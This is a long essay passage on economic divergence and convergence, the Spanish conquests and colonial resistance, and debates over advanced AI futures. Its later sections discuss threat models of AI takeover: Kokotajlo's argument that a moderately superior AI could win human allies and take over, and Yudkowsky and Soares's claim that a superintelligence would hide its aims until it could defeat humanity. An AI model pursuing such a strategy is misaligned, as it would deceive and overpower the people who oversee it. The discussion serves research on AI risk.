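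*A Pomeranzian Growth Theory of the Great Divergence* (2021) turns this argument into a model in which the outcome depends on how quickly land constraints ease. An economy can industrialise only if its population is below a limit set by its land, because otherwise it needs every worker to grow food. Suppose the population is 10 million and the limit is 8 million. If coal and colonies raise the limit to 12 million at once, the economy can industrialise. If the limit instead rises by 0.5% a year, it takes about 81 years to reach 12 million, and a population growing at the same rate will have reached 15 million by then, so the economy still cannot industrialise. This resembles rate-induced tipping, since the outcome depends on how quickly conditions change, although nobody has shown that England was ever so close to the limit.

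### Two peaks

By the 1980s many economists expected poor countries to catch up, because they could borrow technology that rich countries had already paid to develop. In the 1990s the economist Danny Quah tested this by sorting 118 countries into five groups by income per person relative to the world average, and counting how often they changed group between 1962 and 1985. The table gives his estimates of the chances of moving between groups, rounded, and the share of countries that would eventually be in each group if those chances never changed.

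| Income relative to the world average | Chance of moving down in a year | Chance of moving up in a year | Eventual share of countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under a quarter | – | 3% | 25% |
| A quarter to a half | 5% | 4% | 15% |
| A half to the average | 4% | 4% | 15% |
| The average to twice the average | 4% | 2% | 15% |
| Over twice the average | 1% | – | 30% |

The eventual distribution is bimodal, a pattern that Quah called "twin peaks".

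In this calculation, no country is permanently stuck in one group. A country in the poorest group stays there for about 33 years on average before moving up, and then often falls back. It takes about 425 years on average to reach the richest group for the first time. The peaks persist because countries rarely move between groups, and because the middle groups lose countries to both richer and poorer groups.

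The pattern is also sensitive to small changes in the estimated chances of moving between groups. If the chance of leaving the poorest group were 5% a year instead of 3%, the four lower groups would each end up with about 17% of countries, and the lower peak would vanish. In 2001, Michael Kremer, Alexei Onatski and James Stock measured moves over five years instead of one, to reduce the influence of temporary ups and downs, and the eventual share of countries in the richest group rose to 72%. But the transition would be very slow, and some measures of inequality would rise before they fell.

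### Traps and late starts

Two different processes could produce twin peaks. One is a poverty trap, in which a country stays poor because it is poor. Many versions rely on a threshold. Suppose a country with capital k per worker produces √k with traditional methods and 2√k with modern ones. Modern methods require roads, power and machines, which take at least k = 30. People save 20% of output, and 5% of the capital wears out each year.

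A traditional economy then settles at k = 16, where savings exactly replace what wears out, and produces 4 per worker. A modern one settles at k = 64 and produces 16 per worker. A country that starts at k = 29 declines to the poor state, and one that starts at k = 31 grows to the rich one. Roodman found similar sensitivity in a four-input simulation of the world economy. When the starting levels of technology and capital differed by about 0.3% between two runs, one run ended in permanent stagnation and the other in explosive growth.

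The trap disappears if conditions change enough. If people save 28% of output, the level at which a traditional economy would settle rises to just above k = 31, so the economy crosses the threshold before reaching it and keeps growing. If people later go back to saving 20%, the economy stays rich, an example of hysteresis. Cheaper machinery would also remove the trap by lowering the threshold. If the threshold fell to 15, every poor country would already be past it.

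The other explanation is that countries pass through the same stages of growth at different times, which would separate them into groups for a while even without a trap. *Population, Technology, and Growth* (Galor and Weil, 1998) models a single economy that passes through three regimes: stagnation, growth that mostly goes into a larger population, and lasting growth in income per person. Suppose two countries are equally rich in 1800. One grows by 2% a year from then on, while the other stagnates until 1950 and then grows by 5% a year. By 1950 the leader is about 19 times as rich, and the latecomer needs a little over a century to catch up. The two are therefore in different groups for most of 250 years, though nothing held the latecomer in a stable poor state.

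The best test of these explanations is whether poor countries stay poor. South Korea was among the poorer countries in 1960 and is now rich. China and Vietnam have also grown quickly from very low incomes. Aart Kraay and David McKenzie reviewed the evidence in 2014 and found that most of the poorest countries of 1960 had since grown. They found little support for traps that keep whole countries poor permanently. A few countries, several of them with long civil wars, are hardly richer than they were in 1960. A trap could explain these cases, but so could repeated shocks or bad government.

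### The middle fills

In *Converging to Convergence* (2021), Michael Kremer, Jack Willis and Yang You repeated the convergence tests of the 1990s with 25 more years of data. They found that richer countries grew slightly faster on average than poorer ones between 1985 and 1995. By the decade to 2015, poorer countries were growing faster on average, closing about 0.7% of the income gap each year. Dev Patel, Justin Sandefur and Arvind Subramanian (2021) likewise found that poorer countries had been catching up since the mid-1990s. They also found that middle-income countries had grown faster than either richer or poorer ones since the mid-1980s, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they tend to become either rich or poor.

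Patel and colleagues attribute the change mainly to faster and steadier growth in poor countries, while Kremer and colleagues give slower growth in rich countries a larger role. A narrowing gap is better news if poor countries are growing faster than if rich countries are stalling.

Even at the improved rate, catching up is slow. A country with a tenth of the leader's income would grow about 1.6 percentage points a year faster than the leader and would have about 15% of the leader's income after thirty years. Closing half the gap, in percentage terms, would take about a century.

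The middle of the world's income distribution filled sooner and more completely when measured by people instead of countries. On a scale where each step doubles income, estimates show two humps in the 1970s and one by the 2010s. China and India account for much of the change, because together they have over a third of the world's people. The estimates partly rely on the assumption that incomes within each country are smoothly distributed, which helps to fill any gaps. But other evidence also shows a large change at the bottom. The vast majority of people lived in extreme poverty in the early nineteenth century, and an essay from the Hoover Institution puts the share today at less than 10%.

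### Whether poor countries are still catching up

More recent figures are discouraging for the typical poor country. In January 2025 the World Bank reported that income per person in developing countries other than China and India had grown about half a percentage point a year more slowly than in wealthy economies since 2014. In June 2025 it reported that total output in developing economies had grown by less than 4% a year in the 2020s, down from about 6% in the 2000s and 5% in the 2010s. According to its January 2026 forecast, about one in four developing economies was still poorer per person at the end of 2025 than in 2019, while nearly all advanced economies were richer.

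China and India continue to grow much faster than the large rich economies, so the average person in the developing world is still catching up even though many countries are not. The 2021 studies use pre-pandemic data that include the 2000s, when high commodity prices helped many poor exporters. It is too early to tell whether the slowdown marks the end of convergence or an interruption caused by the pandemic, debt and weaker trade.

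Whether industrialisation produced two groups of countries therefore depends on when one asks. An economist in 1985 would have seen more than a century of widening gaps and two peaks in the data, and could reasonably have concluded that the division was permanent. Within about ten years, poorer countries had begun to catch up. The clusters were real, and hundreds of millions of people spent their lives in the poorer one, but countries could still leave it. The convergence that followed may not be permanent either, as it has lasted for a much shorter time than the divergence did.

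## Encounters between societies with unequal technology

Between 1519 and 1533, small groups of Spaniards overthrew the rulers of the two largest states in the Americas. This happened long before industrialisation opened the income gap between countries, but the Spaniards had steel, horses and ocean-going ships, which their opponents lacked. Some writers on AI cite these conquests as evidence that a small group with somewhat better technology can take over a much larger society. But other societies that met better-armed outsiders stayed independent for centuries, and Japan never became a colony.

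### Mexico, 1519–1521

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 soldiers, 100 sailors, 14 small cannons and fewer than twenty horses. The Aztec Empire, an alliance of cities led by Tenochtitlan, collected tribute from several million people. Its capital stood on an island in a lake and had perhaps 200,000 inhabitants.

Many of the Aztec empire's subjects and neighbours resented it. Tlaxcala, a confederation surrounded by Aztec lands, fought Cortés for about two weeks and then became his most important ally. He entered Tenochtitlan in November 1519 and took the emperor Moctezuma hostage within a week.

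For several months Cortés gave orders through Moctezuma. Then the governor of Cuba sent about 1,400 soldiers to arrest Cortés for exceeding his authority. Cortés marched to the coast, captured their commander in a night attack and persuaded the soldiers to join him. While he was away, his deputy massacred Aztec nobles at a festival, and the city turned against the Spaniards. Moctezuma died in the fighting, killed either by stones his own people threw or by the Spaniards. When the Spaniards fled on the night of 30 June 1520, they lost roughly 800 to 1,200 people. The Tlaxcalans could have killed the survivors but sheltered them.

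Smallpox reached central Mexico later that year and killed the new emperor, Cuitláhuac. This epidemic killed an estimated 30–50% of Mexico's people, according to *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying* (Koch, Brierley and colleagues, 2019). The disease also killed many Tlaxcalans but few Spaniards, because most Spaniards had become immune in childhood.

Cortés began the final siege of Tenochtitlan in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards, 86 horses, 16 cannons and 13 small warships built for the surrounding lake. Estimates of his local allies range from 50,000 to 200,000, so Spaniards made up at most about 2% of his army. The city fell after eleven weeks.

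### Peru, from 1532

Francisco Pizarro had 168 soldiers when he marched inland to meet the Inca ruler Atahualpa in 1532. An epidemic, usually identified as smallpox, had spread through the Inca Empire a few years earlier and killed the previous emperor and his heir. Two of the emperor's other sons, Atahualpa and Huáscar, then fought a civil war, which Atahualpa had just won when Pizarro arrived.

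Atahualpa came to the meeting with thousands of attendants, most of them unarmed. The Spaniards ambushed them with guns, horses and steel swords, killed many of them and captured Atahualpa. He kept giving orders from captivity, and his generals did not attack for fear that the Spaniards would kill him. The Spaniards collected an enormous ransom in gold and silver, then killed him anyway in 1533. Supporters of Huáscar then helped Pizarro take the capital, Cuzco, and he installed another brother, Manco Inca, as a puppet ruler.

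Manco rebelled in 1536. His armies destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements and besieged Cuzco for months, but could not retake it. The Spaniards had fewer than 1,000 local allies at the start of the siege and more than 4,000 later, as members of Manco's family changed sides. Manco retreated to the mountains, where his successors ruled a small Inca state until 1572.

The central government of the Inca Empire fell within about a year, but organised resistance lasted for forty years. Village life changed even more slowly at first. In both Mexico and Peru, the Spaniards kept many local rulers in place and took over the existing tribute and forced labour systems. A farmer far from the capital might at first have noticed little change except in who received the tribute.

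### How many people died

The population of the Americas declined for over a century after the first Europeans arrived. Koch and colleagues combined 119 published regional estimates and calculated that about 60.5 million people lived there in 1492. They put the 1600 population at about 6 million, a decline of 54.5 million, or 90%.

Koch and colleagues put the population loss between 1492 and 1600 at 87–92%. This range is too narrow because it covers only the middle half of their estimates for 1492, from 44.8 to 78.2 million, and treats the 6 million for 1600 as fixed. Published figures for the population left in the seventeenth century run from 4.5 to 14.4 million. Combining these ranges gives losses from 68% (44.8 million falling to 14.4 million) to 94% (78.2 million falling to 4.5 million). Koch and colleagues also gave every published estimate equal weight, whatever its quality. A loss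 of about 90% is a reasonable central estimate, but anything from about 70% to 95% is plausible.

Spread evenly over 108 years, a 90% loss is about 2.1% a year, close to the rate at which the invented river port in the opening section shrank. The real decline came in waves. After the smallpox of 1520, an epidemic in the 1540s may have killed up to 80% of Mexico's remaining people. Parts of coastal Peru lost only about a tenth of their population at first. The losses compounded because one new disease followed another. Eight epidemics that each killed 30% of the survivors would leave about 6% of the original population.

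The Spanish conquest made the epidemics worse, which in turn made further conquest easier. The Spaniards also killed people in war, enslaved them and moved them away from their fields. Sick people could not harvest crops or nurse one another, so hunger killed some who might have recovered. Scholars have suggested that low genetic diversity made the diseases deadlier, but Koch and colleagues report no evidence that it did.

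### From destruction to independence

The Aztecs and Incas lost their governments unusually fast. The table gives approximate dates for a wider set of societies, beginning with each society's first serious contact or conflict with the power that threatened it.

| Society | Contact | Loss of independence | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taino of Hispaniola | 1492 | About 1504 | 12 |
| Aztec Empire | 1519 | 1521 | 2 |
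| Inca Empire | 1532 | 1533, with a remnant until 1572 | 1 to 40 |
| Itza Maya | 1525 | 1697 | 172 |
| Mapuche | 1550 | 1883 | 333 |
| Maori | 1769 | Between 1840 and 1872 | 71 to 103 |
| Ethiopia | 1885 | 1936, regained in 1941 | 51 |
| Japan | 1853 | Never colonised | – |

The Taino, the first people Spain conquered in the Americas, suffered the most complete destruction. Spaniards forced them to mine gold and grow food on Hispaniola, the island now divided between Haiti and the Dominican Republic. A census in 1508 counted 60,000 indigenous people there. The population had fallen by 80% if it started at 300,000, or by 98.5% if it started at the 4 million that the friar Bartolomé de las Casas reported. Smallpox did not arrive until 1518, so forced labour, hunger, violence and other diseases must have caused the earlier deaths.

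The Taino chiefdoms had almost disappeared by the middle of the sixteenth century, but some Taino survived, and many had children with Spaniards and Africans. A large share of people in Puerto Rico and the Dominican Republic today have Taino ancestors, and some identify as Taino.

Tlaxcala did better by siding with the Spaniards against the Aztecs, although it too became part of the Spanish empire. Its people kept their own town government, paid a lighter tribute than most and did not have to serve individual Spanish landlords. Their nobles could ride horses and carry swords, which the Spaniards usually forbade to indigenous people. Some of these privileges lasted until Mexico became independent in 1821. Epidemics still killed most of the population, and Spanish officials often broke their promises.

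The Itza Maya lived around a lake in what is now northern Guatemala. Cortés passed through in 1525, and the Itza remained independent for another 172 years behind a wide belt of forest. In 1697, a Spanish force built a warship on the lake and took the island capital in a single morning. Their defeat was as abrupt as the fall of Tenochtitlan, though it came almost two centuries later.

In southern Chile, the Mapuche killed the Spanish governor in 1553 and were fighting on horseback within a generation. In 1598 they began a war that drove the Spaniards out of all their towns south of the Biobío River. Spain accepted the river as a frontier in 1641. Chile conquered the territory between 1861 and 1883, with modern rifles, railways and a much larger population than the early colonists had.

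Maori chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi with Britain in 1840. The English text gave Britain sovereignty, while the Maori text gave it a more limited right to govern and promised the chiefs continued authority over their lands. The two sides fought several wars between 1845 and 1872. Maori fighters already had muskets and built earthworks that withstood artillery, and they won some battles against regular troops. But the settlers soon outnumbered them, and the government confiscated more than a million hectares. The Maori population fell to about 42,000 in 1896 and has since grown to nearly a million. Parliament has reserved seats for Maori since 1867, and the treaty still influences law and politics.

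Ethiopia defeated an Italian invasion at Adwa in 1896. The emperor Menelik II had bought modern rifles from European suppliers, including Italians, and brought about 100,000 soldiers to the battle. Italy recognised Ethiopia's independence but kept neighbouring Eritrea. It invaded again in 1935, with aircraft and poison gas, and occupied the country until British, Ethiopian and other forces drove it out in 1941.

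Japan responded to foreign pressure by adopting foreign technology. After American warships arrived in 1853, the government signed treaties that limited its control over tariffs and exempted foreigners from Japanese courts. Reformers overthrew that government in 1868 and built a modern army, navy and industry. Japan defeated Russia in 1905 and had colonized Taiwan and Korea by 1910.

### Why the outcomes differed

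Ethiopians and Japanese had long lived with smallpox and measles, unlike the Maori and the peoples of the Americas. But disease cannot explain the differences within the Americas, because the Mapuche caught many of the same diseases as the Aztecs and Incas and stayed independent for centuries longer.

Political organisation helps explain that difference. The Aztecs and Incas each had a ruler whom an invader could seize and a capital to which people already paid tribute. The Mapuche had no permanent central ruler, so capturing one leader did little to end their resistance. Central government could also be an advantage, since Menelik could not have assembled such a large army without the support of most of Ethiopia's regional rulers. It helped most when the whole country accepted the ruler, and least during a succession dispute.

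Societies that were harder to reach often had more time to adapt. Forest protected the Itza for generations, and the long voyage to New Zealand kept the number of settlers small until the 1840s. The Mapuche had decades to master cavalry. Aztec commanders adapted quickly, but they had only two years and learned most of their lessons by losing battles. Japan's rulers could also follow events elsewhere through Dutch traders, who told them about China's defeat by Britain in the Opium War and warned them that the American ships were coming.

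Rivalry among the stronger powers helped Ethiopia because Menelik could buy weapons from one European country to use against another. The Aztecs and Incas had no rival European country to buy from. The Spaniards fought among themselves in both conquests, but these divisions were hard to exploit. Manco Inca tried by sheltering several enemies of the Pizarro family, but the men he sheltered later murdered him.

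These explanations overlap too much for eight cases to show which mattered most. Japan, for example, was far away, largely spared new epidemics, well informed and soon under a strong central government. The cases also include unusually successful resistance, so they show the range of outcomes but not how common each was. Most of the societies that European powers tried to conquer between 1500 and 1914 lost their independence for a time.

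### The conquistadors as precedents for AI takeover

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at AI Impacts, brought the conquests into the debate over AI. He argues that a small force can occasionally conquer a large part of the world quickly, even if it starts with a tiny share of the world's resources, has only moderately better technology and strategy, knows little about the place it is invading and suffers from internal quarrels.

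Kokotajlo's third example is Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander who set out to control Indian Ocean trade by seizing the main ports. Afonso usually had about a thousand European soldiers. He took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511, against opponents who sometimes had more cannons than he did. Neither plague nor civil war explains his success, so Kokotajlo uses it to argue that the other two conquests did not depend on them either.

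Kokotajlo thinks technology explains only part of the pattern. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them and left. He suggests that the Europeans also had better strategy and diplomacy because they had more experience of such encounters. Pizarro knew how Cortés had captured Moctezuma, while the Incas had not heard of the Aztecs' fate.

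In the short talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes conquest as a process of persuading people to obey, in which each victory attracts allies who help to win the next. An AI might therefore need only a moderate lead to take over, along with human allies who thought they were using it for their own ends. Kokotajlo is replying to people who assume that an AI could take over only if it were stronger than the rest of the world combined.

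Such growth can be very fast. Suppose a force of 500 doubles in size by gaining allies each time it wins a battle. After seven victories it has 64,000 people. But if such a force has an 80% chance of winning each battle and one defeat would destroy it, only about 21% of such forces would win all seven, and historians would remember those few as brilliant.

### Objections to the comparison

The conquests depended so heavily on local allies that "small force" may be the wrong description. Cortés led a large indigenous coalition against an unpopular empire. The Tlaxcalans, who had long been at war with that empire, found him a useful ally. Kokotajlo accepts this and treats the alliances as part of his case, because he wants to explain how the smallest partner ended up in charge. But the Spaniards took control with the help of continuing reinforcements from a kingdom of several million people,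 and of epidemics that killed allies who might have turned on them. Kokotajlo also notes that claiming to represent a powerful state may have helped Cortés and Pizarro gain an audience.

Several readers, including Matthew Barnett, objected that the original post gave too little weight to disease. Kokotajlo first added a caveat limiting his claim to times of chaos and disruption, then withdrew it after reading three long histories. He explains some of his reasons in *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, where he had recorded his expectations before reading William Prescott's nineteenth-century account. He concluded that without smallpox Cortés would still have had a more than 10% chance of winning, and possibly more than 50%, because Cortés had effectively ruled Mexico for months before the disease arrived.

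Cortés's first entry into Tenochtitlan shows that he could reach the centre of power without the help of disease, but not that he could hold it. He controlled a hostage whose authority was declining, and when the city rebelled, its people drove him out with heavy losses. He held the city only after an epidemic had killed much of its population and its leader.

The disagreement partly depends on how much power a society loses when many of its people die. If power falls in proportion to population, the Aztecs would still vastly outnumber a thousand Spaniards after losing half their people. If the deaths also destroy the chain of command and the food supply, they could lose far more power. The Black Death killed 30–50% of Europeans without allowing small bands of outsiders to seize their kingdoms, which supports Kokotajlo. But Europe's neighbours were dying of plague too, whereas the Spaniards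 in Mexico were largely immune to the diseases killing the Aztecs.

Kokotajlo may also understate the technological gap. The Aztecs and Incas had neither iron weapons nor cavalry, both of which had existed in Europe and Asia for more than two thousand years. After reading Prescott, he ranked horses as the most important Spanish advantage in Mexico, followed by steel armour, steel weapons and guns, and thought the ships on the lake might rank higher than last. When a listener at his talk suggested that armour had made the Spaniards almost invulnerable, he replied that many had exchanged it for Aztec cotton armour and that the Aztecs nearly wiped them out several times. Even so, the Spanish lead was large compared with the usual gap between armies that developed while fighting each other.

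Another problem is that the chosen cases may include only successes. Kokotajlo denies this, arguing that the Aztec and Inca empires were the largest in the Americas and the Spaniards conquered both. When asked at the talk about failed conquistadors, he said that perhaps six to twelve other parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or other causes.

Some of those failures were substantial. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated on the coast, led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four of them reached Mexico. Hernando de Soto's expedition of more than 600 people travelled through what is now the south-eastern United States between 1539 and 1543 but failed to conquer it, and about half of its members died, including de Soto. Afonso failed to capture Aden in 1513, which left the Red Sea open to rival traders. Chinese ships defeated a Portuguese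 fleet in 1521.

If we count only the two great American empires, the Spaniards succeeded in both attempts, which is very little evidence about the odds. Even if each attempt had only a 25% chance, both would succeed one time in sixteen. The attempts were also not independent, because Pizarro copied Cortés.

A commenter on Kokotajlo's predictions adds that the Spaniards had much less success against the more fragmented Maya, and that the Portuguese achieved little in Japan or China. The commenter also thinks that calling Cortés a conqueror repeats his propaganda, since Spanish control remained thin for so long. Kokotajlo replies that a society is conquered once it has no realistic chance of expelling the invaders, even if the worst consequences come much later. This test is sensible but can usually be applied only in hindsight. Manco Inca came close to retaking Cuzco three years after the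 Spaniards captured it, and the Mapuche expelled the Spaniards from land the Spaniards had lived on for almost fifty years.

The comparison also assumes that a hostile AI exists. Another essay, *Cortés AI risk and the dynamics of competing conquerors*, uses Cortés to consider how several power-seeking AIs might behave, and acknowledges that the analogy assumes a failure of alignment, the attempt to give AIs the goals their makers intend. The conquests cannot show how likely such a failure is, but they do refute the general claim that an attacker must begin with more power than everyone else combined. Cortés and Pizarro each started with a few hundred soldiers and gained most of their strength from the societies they were attacking.

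## Whether advanced AI leads to two kinds of future or many

Forecasts of advanced AI combine a claim about the path with a claim about the outcome, and people who agree on one often disagree on the other. Measurements already give some evidence about the path, but people have to rely on theories about machine intelligence, politics and value to predict the outcome.

### A steady index and a sudden benchmark

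The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score rose from 142 in December 2024 (OpenAI's o1) to 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) and 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra). Epoch estimates that progress sped up in 2024 and that the index has since risen by about 14 points a year.

Scores on single tests can move far more abruptly. ARC-AGI-3 presents AI systems with unfamiliar puzzle environments, all of which humans can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, when it launched in March 2026 the best AI score was 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% on 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on 3 September.

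Part of the contrast comes from the scale. A percentage cannot go below 0 or above 100, so a system whose ability grows steadily will seem to improve slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top. Odds have no upper limit. If we treat the scores as chances of success, the odds were about 1 to 200 in March, 1 to 2.3 in July and 1.7 to 1 in September. They roughly tripled each month in both periods, which is extremely fast, but they did not jump between July and September. Three scores are too few to establish a trend.

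Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day with different supporting software, which managed the model's working memory using features OpenAI had designed, so a change outside the model can also produce a jump.

### Whether AI research feeds on itself

The path could become much steeper if AI systems helped to build better AI systems, which in turn helped even more. Nick Bostrom notes in *The Future of Humanity* (2009) that this feedback is not enough on its own, because researchers tend to make the easiest improvements first. Intelligence therefore has to grow faster than the difficulty of the next improvement.

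Suppose each generation of AI makes research 1.5 times as fast. If each new generation takes 1.2 times as much work as the last, the gaps between generations shrink from 1 year to 0.8, then 0.64, and infinitely many generations would fit into five years. Some limit would have to prevent that, as with the growth formulas that predict infinite output. If each new generation instead takes twice as much work as the last, the gaps lengthen from 1 year to 1.3, then 1.8.

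AI companies report that their systems are doing more of the research. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. OpenAI also said in September that it had built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security, more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

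An independent check was less favourable. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results.

The capabilities index does not yet show that AI's growing share of the work has sped up progress. It rose by about 16 points a year between GPT-5 and Astra, close to the earlier trend. A feedback loop is still possible, because one that began in 2026 might take time to show up in the index, and help from AI may already be offsetting the added difficulty of harder problems.

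### Sudden, gradual and ordinary futures

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect a sudden takeover. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers cannot choose exactly what goals AI systems acquire in training. They conclude that a superintelligence, an AI much better than people at almost every mental task, would pursue aims incompatible with human survival and hide those aims until it could defeat humanity. They are more confident about this ending than about the events leading up to it. They forecast only this outcome if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, so in their view a good future depends on nobody doing so.

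In a comment on *Five Worlds of AI*, a blog post by the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak, Yudkowsky writes that this AI need not be obsessed with one goal, such as making paperclips, as critics sometimes picture it. He says it could have thousands of desires, most of them easy to satisfy, as long as the rest would use up the nearby galaxies and none required happy humans. Barak replies that no AI could predict the distant future, so a prudent one would conserve humans in case they proved useful.

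Barak's argument gives an AI a reason to keep some people alive, but not to leave them in charge. Forethought would count a nearly worthless future as an existential catastrophe even if the AI that created it conserved humans as humans have conserved giant pandas.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower loss of human influence in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI takes over those roles, institutions have less reason to serve people, even if no AI rebels or deceives anyone. People who lose economic influence may then lose the political influence they would need to regain it. Kulveit and colleagues think this could become effectively irreversible, so a gradual path could still lead to an absorbing state.

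Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor see little reason to expect either kind of takeover. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to have large effects because people and organisations adapt slowly. A jump in benchmark scores does not contradict their argument, which concerns how quickly people put inventions to use. They expect people to remain in control, and think that harms such as greater inequality will depend on policy. Their view implies a gradual path with a range of possible outcomes.

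Paul Christiano's forecasts include many bad futures that fall short of extinction. In April 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, and the chance that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46%. The 46% includes the 22% chance of takeover, a 9% chance that most people die from other causes, and a 15% chance of other lasting failures, such as a permanent dystopia.

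Christiano expected most people to die in only about half of AI takeovers. Of the 46% probability he gave to a spoiled future, 26 percentage points were for futures in which most people are still alive. He called the figures rough guesses that changed from day to day, and added that an AI takeover might not even be objectively terrible.

*Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction of the distribution* gives several reasons to expect a wide spread of partly good futures. Weaker AI systems may change society and make it more resilient before stronger ones arrive. An AI could surpass people at mathematics but not at everything. AIs might also find it worthwhile to trade with people. The future would then be a compromise among many groups, as the present is.

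Three of Aaronson and Barak's scenarios also fall between extinction and a machine-made utopia. In one, AI disappoints. In the other two, it changes society as much as the industrial revolution did, mostly for the better in one and mostly for the worse in the other. Aaronson and Barak add that some people might see progress in the same future that others called a dystopia, so even a full description of it might not settle how good it was.

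### Bostrom's case against a permanent middle

An intermediate future might be only temporary. Bostrom sorts humanity's possible futures into four types: extinction, recurrent collapse, a plateau not far above today's level, and posthumanity, by which he means a radical change in conditions such as lifespan or population size. He thinks neither recurrent collapse nor a plateau is likely to last.

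He points out that every past collapse was local and that other societies carried on. For global civilisation to keep collapsing and recovering forever, the cause would have to bring down every new civilisation, however people organised it, without ever killing everyone.

A permanent plateau would also need an unusual cause. Physics seems to allow much more advanced technology, so technical difficulty would cause a plateau only if it blocked every route, including biotechnology and AI. If people chose to stop, every country would have to keep to the decision for tens of thousands of years. Bostrom grants that a very stable political system with strong powers of surveillance might enforce such a decision, which makes a plateau somewhat more durable than a cycle of collapses.

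Extinction is an absorbing state, meaning one that cannot be left. Suppose that lasting safety is another. If each century has a 2% chance of extinction and a 1% chance of lasting safety, the chance that humanity has reached neither after n centuries is 0.97ⁿ.

| Centuries | Still undecided | Extinct | Lastingly safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 73.7% | 17.5% | 8.8% |
| 50 | 21.8% | 52.1% | 26.1% |
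| 100 | 4.8% | 63.5% | 31.7% |

The probability that the outcome is still undecided is about 74% after ten centuries and 5% after a hundred. Extinction is twice as likely as safety in any century, so the probability that it eventually happens is two-thirds.

As Bostrom explains, a narrow band of development is certain to end only if the chance of leaving it does not fall to zero too quickly. If both chances start at the values above but shrink by a tenth every century, there is about a 74% chance that humanity never reaches an end state. If the combined chance of leaving is instead 3% in the first century, 1.5% in the second, 1% in the third and so on, humanity is certain to reach an end state eventually, but there is a 65% chance that it will not have done so after a million centuries.

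A fall in extinction risk alone also changes which end state is more likely. If the risk of extinction shrinks by a tenth each century while the chance of reaching lasting safety stays at 1% per century, the eventual probability of extinction is about 17% instead of 67%.

Even if humanity is certain to reach a permanent state, more than two such states may be possible. Suppose the 1% chance of lasting safety is split equally among ten kinds of permanent society, worth 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the best one. The undecided share still shrinks as in the table, but the surviving futures are spread evenly over ten values.

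Bostrom's category of posthumanity is similarly broad, because he defines it by technology and living conditions, not by how good the result is. He also allows that a posthuman civilisation could fall back to the human condition. His argument therefore supports the claim that intermediate levels of technology are temporary more strongly than the claim that only two outcomes are possible.

### Dichotomy and Maxipok

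Forethought defines Dichotomy as the claim that the difference human-originating intelligent life makes to the value of the universe is "very strongly bimodal, no matter what actions we take". On this view, the values of likely futures cluster near zero and at some high value, and nothing anyone does can move them outside those clusters. Forethought's *Against Maxipok* attributes this definition to William MacAskill and Guive Assadi.

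They argue against Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb for doing the most good impartially. The rule is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. If Dichotomy is true, improving a future that is already in the good cluster achieves very little, so almost all the good anyone can do for the long term comes from making the bad cluster less likely.

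To compare the two ways of helping, Forethought divides the effect of an action into two parts:

change in expected value = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the average value of the future if humanity avoids it. The subscripts 1 and 0 mean with and without the action. The first part measures the benefit of lowering the risk, and the rest measures the change in how good the future is if humanity avoids catastrophe.

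In Forethought's example, terrorists with advanced biological weapons create a 1% risk of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would also lock in more authoritarian rule and make the future 5% less valuable at all later times. If a surviving future without that government is worth 100, removing the risk adds 1 to the expected value and the worse government subtracts 5, so expected value falls from 99 to 95, or about 4%.

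Maxipok recommends the world government anyway. If the risk of extinction were 6%, the recommendation would be correct, because the world government would raise expected value from 94 to 95.

The choice between reducing the risk of catastrophe and improving the futures that avoid it could matter a great deal. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe, and that a surviving future would be worth 10% of the best feasible one. Removing all the risk would then gain 2% of the best feasible value (20% × 10%). Making every surviving future as good as possible would gain 72% (80% × 90%), or 36 times as much.

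Under Dichotomy, the comparison reverses. If surviving futures were worth 95% of the best, removing the risk would gain 19% and improving those futures only 4%. MacAskill says his views are close to his illustrative figures but admits that improving surviving futures may be harder than preventing catastrophe.

### Convergence on a good society

In a reply included at the end of Beckstead's *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* (2013), Bostrom mentions the idea that many sufficiently good civilisations would "asymptote to the optimal track", or come ever closer to the best possible course. Forethought compares this to a planet's gravity capturing an object that comes close enough. On this view, a society good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value would go on to achieve about 90%.

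Forethought doubts that power and time would have this effect on everyone. An immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid moral arguments to keep their present preferences. Societies without a dictator could also adopt a mistaken ideology or remain bound by earlier generations' decisions.

Some defenders of convergence argue that if a civilisation became very rich, even a weak wish to do good could lead people to spend nearly all its resources on moral causes. Suppose a person's satisfaction is ln(x) + 0.01y, where x is what they spend on themselves and y is what they spend on moral causes. Each extra unit of personal spending adds less than the one before, and beyond 100 units it adds less than a unit spent on a moral cause. A person with 200 units therefore gives away half, while a person with a million gives away 99.99%.

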